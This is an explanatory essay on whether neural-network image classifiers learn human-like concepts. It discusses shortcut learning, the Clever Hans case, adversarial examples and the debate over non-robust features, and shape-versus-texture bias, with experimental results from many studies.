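# Do neural network categories match human concepts?

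## What would it mean for a network's category to match a human concept?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "sweater". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn how to label pictures from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The good ones give the same label as people on most of the pictures in standard tests. Such a network may have learned something close to the human concept of a wolf, or it may have found some other way of sorting the pictures that happens to give the same answers.

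Many researchers in machine learning lean towards the first reading. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows: networks can now do things that only people could do before, and people do these things using concepts, so the networks must have developed the same concepts. The conclusion does not follow, because there may be other ways of doing the same things. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks develop the same concepts anyway, and how often.

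Here, a network's category is the set of inputs to which it gives the same label. A human concept is one that at least some people use and can communicate about. "Smartphone" is a human concept now but was not one a hundred years ago. Freiesleben adopts this undemanding definition of a human concept to avoid the question of what concepts are, about which philosophers and psychologists hold several rival theories.

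### How a classifier learns its categories

Training starts from a large collection of labelled pictures. The network receives each picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes on the result. The last layer produces a score for every possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

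At the start, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. A formula called the loss function measures how far the answers are from the labels, and gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the answers are mostly right, but no one has stated what a wolf is at any point in the procedure. The loss also need not reflect how people see the relations between animals. The simplest version penalizes all wrong labels equally, so calling a leopard a cheetah is as bad as calling it an elephant.

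Under that simplest loss, the best possible classifier picks, for each picture *x*, the label *y* with the highest probability given that picture, P(*y* | *x*). Freiesleben thinks the practical success of networks is good evidence that they come close to this ideal in many settings, although no theory guarantees it. For a classifier with this aim, any property of the picture that shifts a label's probability is worth using, whether or not it has anything to do with being a wolf. Such properties are called features, and they include the shape of the ears, a patch of fur texture, a photographer's watermark and the colour of the ground.

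A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network. It differs from the features that decide the label, because the activity can contain information that has little influence on that label.

To test a network, engineers hold back part of the labelled collection, often a random fifth, during training. The test accuracy is the share of these unseen pictures that the network labels correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Testing on unseen pictures reveals when a network has merely memorised its training pictures. But the held-back pictures come from the same source as the rest, so the score only estimates how often the network will agree with human labels on more pictures of that kind.

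### Labels, features and roles

A match could mean at least three things. The least demanding is a match of labels, where the network and people put the same items under the same heading. A match of features also requires that the same properties of the item lead both to the label. A match of role requires that the category play the same part in reasoning that the concept plays for people. Freiesleben draws a related distinction between a concept's abstractional role, which is to settle what it applies to, and its functional role, which is to enable certain tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen, but she may have learned it only in part and fail when one of the numbers is negative.

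Two image classifiers can use very different features and still be impossible to tell apart by their scores. In an invented example, a test set contains photographs of 100 wolves and 100 dogs, with 95 of the wolves on snow and 5 on grass, and 95 of the dogs on grass and 5 on snow. One classifier uses only the ground, labelling any animal on snow a wolf and any animal on grass a dog. It gets 95 wolves and 95 dogs right, so it scores 95%. Another classifier uses the animal's muzzle, ears and build, and it also scores 95% because some of the photographs are blurred.

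Now suppose that people use both classifiers in a region where each animal stands on snow half the time. The ground rule labels half the wolves and half the dogs correctly, so it scores 50%, no better than a coin flip. The other classifier still scores about 95%. Wolves are the same here, but the probability that an animal on snow is a wolf has dropped from 0.95 in the test set to 0.5. In general, the ground rule's score equals *p*, the share of animals that stand on their usual ground, and whoever collects the pictures determines *p*. If every wolf in the test set had stood on snow and every dog on grass, the rule would have scored 100%, so even perfect agreement on labels doesn't show which features a classifier uses.

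Even if a network and a person rely on the same features, the category may not play the same role in their reasoning. The classifier that uses muzzle, ears and build relies on what people rely on when they glance at an animal. But a person who has the concept of a wolf can also infer that the animal eats meat and that its cubs will grow up to be wolves. If someone sheared a wolf and dyed it to look like a husky, most people who knew what had happened would say it was still a wolf. Children also say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat. A classifier with two labels cannot draw the inferences about meat and cubs, and it would probably label the dyed wolf "dog", because the shearing and dyeing changed the features that it and people both use at a glance. A system with richer outputs might do better, and philosophers dispute how much of the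 role a system must reproduce before it has the concept.

### Four kinds of feature

Freiesleben sorts the features behind a label into four kinds, using the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network might use definitional features, such as the shape that makes a thing a shoe. It might use cues that make a label likely and that people also use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater. It might use cues that make a label likely but that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters. Or it might use spurious features, which are peculiar to one collection of pictures. These could include the color red, if the sweaters in the collection are mostly red, or a white background, if all the shoes were photographed against a white wall.

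A network's features match those of a human concept only if they are definitional or are cues that people also use. Neither the sweater texture nor the white wall meets this test, but differing from human concepts and being unreliable are separate faults, and a network can have either one alone. A network that relies on the texture may keep identifying sweaters correctly anywhere, though for reasons no customer would give, while one that relies on the wall will fail in a shop with different walls.

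Networks seem to use all four kinds. Freiesleben points to transfer learning, the common practice of adapting parts of a trained network to a new task with little new data. It works well, and it would not if the original network had picked up only spurious features.

The snow under the wolf is harder to classify than the white wall. If wolves live in snowier places than dogs, snow is a plausible cue, and people also use the setting to some extent. They recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, but their performance drops much less than that of networks when the surroundings are missing. A person may use the snow as a hint, but will disregard it after a good look at the animal. So to match a human concept, a network has to rank the features as people do, as well as use the same ones.

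### A horse that could count

The best-known case of right answers from an unintended cue involves a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions mostly by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September a group of thirteen men that included a circus manager found no trickery. The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation in October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst published his account in German in 1907, and the English translation is Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*.

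Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards, 98% of the taps were right if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if nobody had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated them with the result known. Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not.

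The cue turned out to be a movement. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right count, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

Hans had a good record because his regular questioners, above all von Osten, knew the answers and cued him unintentionally. Another hundred performances with them would have improved his record without revealing the cues. Revealing them required a trial in which the questioner did not know the answer. Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans effect" for a model that is right for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that the usual validation procedure typically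 misses the effect, and that the errors appear only once the system is in use.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together phenomena that had gone by several names, including the Clever Hans effect. The current use of the term "shortcut" comes from that paper. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use. In the invented example, the snow is the shortcut, and the move to a region where both animals stand on snow half the time is the shift.

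Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test exposes them. Shortcut rules pass the ordinary test but fail on pictures that differ systematically. The intended rule passes both tests. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned location. It could also have solved the original task by shape, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. No test with the old arrangement could have told these rules apart. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study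 of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, explains the failure of the usual random split the same way: the shortcut is equally present in the training and test data.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on what people want. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) build this into their definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, where a correlation is spurious if it runs through features that are not relevant to the task. Water behind a bird is therefore spurious for someone who wants to know the kind of bird, but relevant for someone who wants to know the habitat. They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds on water, from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature on the pictures of only one class. A larger and more careful collection would remove the signature but not the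 water. The field still has no single formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026).

Steinmann and colleagues give two main reasons why networks take shortcuts when better features are available. The shortcut is often easier to learn, and it is sometimes the less noisy signal in the data. For example, a snowy background fills half the picture whatever pose the animal is in, while its ears can be hidden or out of focus.

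### How the pattern looks in real data

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a flawed wolf classifier, though people sometimes cite the flaw as an accident. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and three did after seeing which parts of the pictures had driven its predictions.

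Their experiment with text is more telling because the shortcuts were already in a standard dataset. They trained a support vector machine, a simpler method than a neural network, to sort newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-back messages. A second version, trained without author names and similar giveaways, scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the second version 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

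For images, the closest real counterpart to the invented example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto water or land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu et al., 2021) reports that 95% of the birds in the training set and half of those in the test set have the matching background. A rule that used only the background would therefore score 50% on the test set. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network, ResNet50, on only the matching pictures. It scored 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so it made some use of the bird, but far too little. When the 240 exceptions were put back, making 4,795 training pictures in all, the scores rose to 93.6% and 74.9%. A few counterexamples improved accuracy a lot, but the network still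 mislabeled about a quarter of the birds in the worst group despite its high overall score.

Newer and much larger systems have reduced the problem without removing it. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Without training on their bird pictures, but with an explicit instruction to ignore the background, its accuracy was 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked 16 vision-language models to count the parts of familiar things. On ordinary pictures, the models were right 91.6% of the time, on average, and people 98.9%. On pictures altered to show an unusual number of parts, people scored 97.5% and the models 49.5%, and most of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number. The ordinary pictures alone would have suggested that models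 and people were doing much the same thing. The models' internal activity contained part of the visual evidence for the correct count, but that evidence had too little influence on the answer.

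## Can networks classify correctly from patterns people cannot see?

People can see the snow behind a wolf once someone points it out, but networks also respond to patterns that people miss even when they look for them. Researchers came across these patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. In a famous example, a faint layer of noise over a photograph of a panda changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", although the photograph looked the same to people.

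An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture's pixels, much as training adjusts the weights, in small steps that raise the score of a chosen wrong label. A limit, ε, keeps the result close to the original. Some attackers let no pixel value change by more than ε, for example by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Others limit the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The altered pictures often fool other networks too, including ones with a different design.

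Earlier explanations mostly attributed these errors to faults in the network, such as overfitting, where a network learns coincidences in its training pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the attacker often changes patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures. If so, these patterns, like the sweater texture in Freiesleben's list, are cues that make a label likely but that people do not use.

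### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to every picture *x*, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. In the simplest case there are two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. Formally, it is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

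where E is the average over all pictures of the kind in question. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf stands for the lowest value that any allowed δ can produce, and γ is above 0. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0.

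Suppose +1 means dog and −1 means cat, and two features each take the value +1 or −1. A shape feature agrees with the label on 90% of pictures, so its average product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint pattern spread across the picture agrees on 95%, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Now suppose an attacker can move the shape feature by up to 0.1 and the faint pattern by up to 2. The average for shape drops to 0.7, which is still positive, so shape is robustly useful. The average for the pattern drops to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the pattern is useful but non-robust, and under attack it points to the wrong label.

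A classifier that adds these two features gets 1 + 1 = 2 for a typical dog. After the attack it gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and labels the image "cat", although the shape has hardly changed. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends on how well a feature helps predict the label, not on whether an attacker could reverse it. In this example the faint pattern predicts the label better than the shape does, so training would favour it.

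A small change to a picture can change a feature a lot if the feature adds up slight deviations at many pixels. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as deer, dog and frog, are only 32 pixels square, but with three colour values per pixel, each consists of 3,072 numbers. Most of the experiments below allow a total change of 0.5, measured as Euclidean distance with each number scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per number, or just over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

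### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The definitions don't settle whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn the correct categories only by using such features.

The researchers first trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then gave every training picture a target label. In one version of the dataset the target was random, and in the other it was the next class on the list, so every deer became a "dog" and every dog a "frog". They altered each picture in 100 small steps to make the network give the target label, keeping the overall change within 0.5, and stored the result under that label instead of the true one. To a person, every picture in the shifted version is mislabelled, because the altered deer still look like deer.

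They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, which has unaltered pictures and correct labels. The network trained on random targets scored 63.3%, and the one trained on shifted targets scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the scores were 87.9% for random targets, 64.4% for shifted targets and 96.6% for ordinary training.

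The shifted version gives the clearest evidence that the patterns generalise. Its "dog" pictures show deer to which the attack has added a faint pattern. A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary deer "dog" and ordinary dogs "frog", and would get almost everything wrong on the normal test. A network that learned from the added patterns would do no better than chance if those patterns were quirks of the original network, absent from real photographs. But the new network correctly labelled 43.7% of the unaltered test pictures, so ordinary photographs of dogs must already contain something like the pattern that the attack added to the deer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), also concludes that such features are useful predictors and not just noise in one training set.

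The new network could have learned the shifted rule from the visible animals, which predicted the training labels perfectly. But it scored only 16.2% against the shifted labels, so the faint patterns had the greater influence. The researchers also repeated the construction with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures to make a network rely less on fragile, or non-robust, features. Attacks on that network no longer supplied strong non-robust features. A new network trained on the resulting pictures scored 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones, as expected if it had learned from the visible animals.

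The random version has the higher score but is the weaker evidence. Its labels start out unrelated to anything visible in the pictures, so a network might learn something from even a slight visible change towards the target. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5% on the normal test after training on the random version, and 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted one. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a more complex classifier might have learned more from those features.

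Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised another doubt. He trained a model on unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels, and it too generalised to the normal test set. He concluded that the original result is one case of a broader phenomenon, in which a model learns from another model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they regard this as the same process as in their own experiment. In their example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will mislabel a horse on grass as "frog", and a new model can learn the useful link between green and frogs from that mistake. Wallace's result does mean that successful learning from wrong labels is not enough to prove that a model used invisible patterns, because the choice of label can carry information about visible ones. In the shifted version, however,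 the true class alone determined the label, so useful information about the correct categories had to come through the small alteration.

### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite, building a training set that keeps only the robust features. For each training picture, they chose another picture at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the changed picture the original's label. The features that the network used should still predict the label, while those it ignored should come from the random starting picture and predict nothing. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network.

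The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and under attacks with two limits on the overall change.

| Training pictures and method | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| "Robust" pictures, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
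| Control pictures, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The choice of training pictures affects how fragile a network becomes. After ordinary training on the "robust" pictures, a network withstood nearly half of the weaker attacks, while one trained the same way on the original pictures withstood almost none.

Later tests have weakened the claim that these pictures contain only robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set and let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. This permits an overall change about seven times as large as the limit of 0.25. Under this attack, an adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy, compared with 2.0% for a network trained on the "robust" pictures. They conclude that the pictures still contain non-robust features. The evidence from the mislabelled pictures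 does not depend on this set, so it holds even if the filtering was poor.

### Attacks that exploit no real pattern

Not every adversarial example exploits a useful non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that do not. He trained one network as the target of the attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. Then he altered each picture so that the target network gave a wrong label while the other ten kept giving the right one. If an alteration added a pattern that really predicts the wrong label, it should have affected the other ten too, so this procedure steers the attack away from such patterns.

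Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but the same pictures made a freshly trained network give the chosen wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A new network trained on pictures from standard attacks scored 23.7% on the normal test, while one trained on his pictures scored 2.5%. The network trained on his pictures scored 75.9% when graded by the shifted labels, so it had learned from the visible animals.

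He also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve it and withstand very large changes to the pictures. But one network trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 training pictures, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the training pictures.

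Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results, but said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from features of the data, so repairing faults in networks will not remove the problem. Nakkiran also objected that the definition of non-robust features is empty because every dataset has them. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust one that gives the same values on all natural pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such artificial combinations, but argue that their experiments rule them out, since a network trained on them would not have generalised. The claim therefore depends more on the retraining results than on the formulas.

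Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much the copies' average answer changed between the original picture and the altered one. They expressed this change as a fraction of the usual difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed class, while a value near 0 means the attack exploited a flaw in the attacked network that the copies don't share, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

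For ordinary networks, very weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly produced changes that the copies also responded to. The two kinds also differed in how often the wrong label remained after small edits. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures slightly, pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time. Pictures built by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum. Their measure assumes that copies of a network learn much the same features.

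Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Their explanation could be compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to represent and so less superposition. In artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

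### Do the patterns help networks that learn without labels?

All the networks so far learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether networks trained in other ways could also use the fragile patterns. They built "robust" and "non-robust" sets with the feature-filtering procedure described above and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network had no labels and learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures.

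On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest was 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well only when training used labels. Adversarial examples made for a network trained in one way rarely fooled networks trained in another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not truly useful and resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

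How much this weakens the original claim depends on what "useful" means. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works for all four training methods, because they think the features people use should do so. That is a reasonable test of whether a pattern captures something general about dogs, and the fragile patterns fail it, but it doesn't test whether an ordinary classifier relies on them. The fragile patterns also differ from shortcuts like the snow behind the wolves, because they still predict labels in new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network trained on shifted labels still scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that differs somewhat from the original.

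### Are people blind to these patterns?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had labelled various adversarial images. Most of their experiments used images that show no real object but get a confident label from a network, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and picked the network's label 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, about 90% of them did better than chance.

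Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this last figure counts people without showing how seldom each of them agreed with the network. Anyone who matched the network on 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and by that rule 45% of people would count as agreeing even if they were blindfolded. On average, people agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments with four labels per image. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible property with the image, such as "table lamp" and "missile" for an orange curve that the network called a volcano, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance.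 Agreement was at chance for images resembling television static, which Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves. People seem to have guessed from colours and outlines, which narrow down the options without singling out one label.

Most of these images also differ from the barely altered photographs that reveal non-robust features. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that the limits of the human eye may be responsible, in which case people's failure to see the gibbon would be weak evidence about how they categorise what they do see. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or pose that anyone can see, so eyesight cannot be the main difference between networks and people.

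In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested how faint changes to photographs affect people's judgements. In their most informative experiment, 389 people compared two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with no time limit. One copy had been altered slightly to push networks towards "cat", and the other towards "truck". People had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Asking both questions about the same pair prevented people from succeeding just by picking the more distorted copy.

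Their choices leaned toward the networks' answers. Across changes of 2 to 16 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the expected copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a change of 2, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. In another experiment, the comparison copy carried a mirror image of the alteration, which has the same size and statistics but no longer fits the photograph. People still favoured the copy with the original alteration.

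The omelette question is odd, as Veerabadran and colleagues admit, and people may have understood it in different ways. The effect is also very small. When people were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16. But they reliably leaned towards the networks' answers, and how strongly they leaned on each picture correlated weakly with how strongly a network did (0.13 to 0.29, depending on the experiment). People seem to pick up some of the same patterns as networks but give them almost no weight when the object is in plain view, so the two differ more in how they rank features than in what they can detect.

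### Which networks rely on them

The evidence is strongest for image classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make shifted-label pictures, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks shared features. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the basic result in 2026. Such classifiers can therefore learn patterns that people do not use, and can classify some new photographs correctly from those patterns alone.

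It is less clear how much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy depends on these fragile patterns. The adversarially trained network in the table relied on them much less and still reached 90.8% on unaltered pictures, about 4 points below the ordinary one, so most of CIFAR-10 can evidently be classified without them. An ordinary network may still rely on them, though, and the network trained on shifted labels gave them more weight than the visible animals.

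Li and colleagues' results suggest that the patterns they tested do not play a large role in networks that learn without labels. However, those patterns came from a network trained with labels, and a network trained without them may have different fragile patterns. None of these experiments involved retraining a language model or a vision-language model on its own adversarial examples, so they do not show whether such systems learn comparable patterns. A successful attack would not show this either, because it might exploit a bug in one model. A researcher would have to check whether the altered inputs also fool independently trained copies, or whether a new model can learn from them.

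## Do networks recognise objects by shape or by texture?

Networks and people may also give different weight to properties that both can detect. In an ordinary photograph, either the outline or the fur is usually enough to identify a cat. If people rely mainly on the outline and a network relies mainly on the fur, they will agree about ordinary photographs of cats but disagree about a glass cat, which has the outline but no fur.

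Texture here means repeated patterns and fine surface detail, such as fur or scales. Global shape, also called configural shape, is the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Local shape is the form of a small part, such as the curve of an ear. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from drawing the line between texture and local shape in different places.

### Silhouettes and scrambled outlines

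Early work suggested that networks use shape much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, studied convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from only a small window of the layer below. They found that networks trained only to label photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape. These networks also accounted for human shape judgements on several image sets where earlier models had mostly failed, and labelled about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

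Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19, a convolutional network that chooses among 1,000 labels. The network ranked the label that matched the shape first for only 5 of the 40, and that label's average rank was 209. Shape influenced the network's labels more for artefacts than for animals.

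Another of their experiments used silhouettes that the networks had already classified correctly. When the researchers rearranged the parts of an object, people's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels. When they kept the overall shape and altered the local detail of the outline, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. The networks could not have been using fur or scales, because a silhouette has none. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, concludes that networks use local features of the contour but seem to have no access to global shape.

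### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images. Each combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test has 1,200 such images from 16 everyday categories. People follow the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet50 typically follow the texture on 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

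A network's texture bias is the number of answers that match the texture, divided by the number that match either the texture or the shape, and its shape bias is the remainder. Suppose a network follows the texture on 30 images out of 100, follows the shape on 10, and gives an unrelated answer on the other 60. Its texture bias is 30/40, or 75%, and its shape bias is 25%. If it became worse at recognising textures and followed them on only 5 images, its shape bias would rise to 10/15, or 67%, although it would still follow the shape on only 10 images. Doshi and colleagues object to the measure because a rise in shape bias need not mean that a network has become better at recognising shapes.

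### Objections to the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the test images because style transfer copies colours and bits of contour as well as texture. A boat repainted in the style of a chair may therefore contain pieces of chair. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised those pieces, but the test would still count the answer as texture-based.

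They also point out that the texture spreads over the background. When an airplane is repainted with the pattern of a clock, the pattern also fills the area around it, so much more of the picture is evidence for "clock" than for "airplane". Convolutional networks add up local evidence from across the picture, which makes them less likely to classify it by shape.

Their remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

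Later results support the objection about the background. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on the images with the background texture removed, and shape bias rose substantially. Training a network on repainted photographs raises its shape bias on the original images by about the same amount.

The icons probably matter less, since people are evidently better with shape even when no icon suggests it. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) had 125 students press keys to name each object's shape in one block of trials and its texture in another. For flat silhouettes filled with another object's texture, the students got 87% of the shapes right and 56% of the textures, and they were slower with the textures.

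Burgert and colleagues also doubt that a forced choice between shape and texture is the right test. In an ordinary photograph, an animal's fur and outline indicate the same category. When the two conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it needs the other one more.

### Removing one cue at a time

Their alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each. They cut the picture into 9 squares and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and did the same with 36 squares to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail while keeping most edges sharp, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people saw each picture in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and then chose from an alphabetical grid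 of category names.

The table shows the share of accuracy retained, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. The modern ResNet50 has the same design as the standard one, but its training was longer and more varied. ViT and CLIP are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and process each patch using information from all the others. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures paired with text.

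| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
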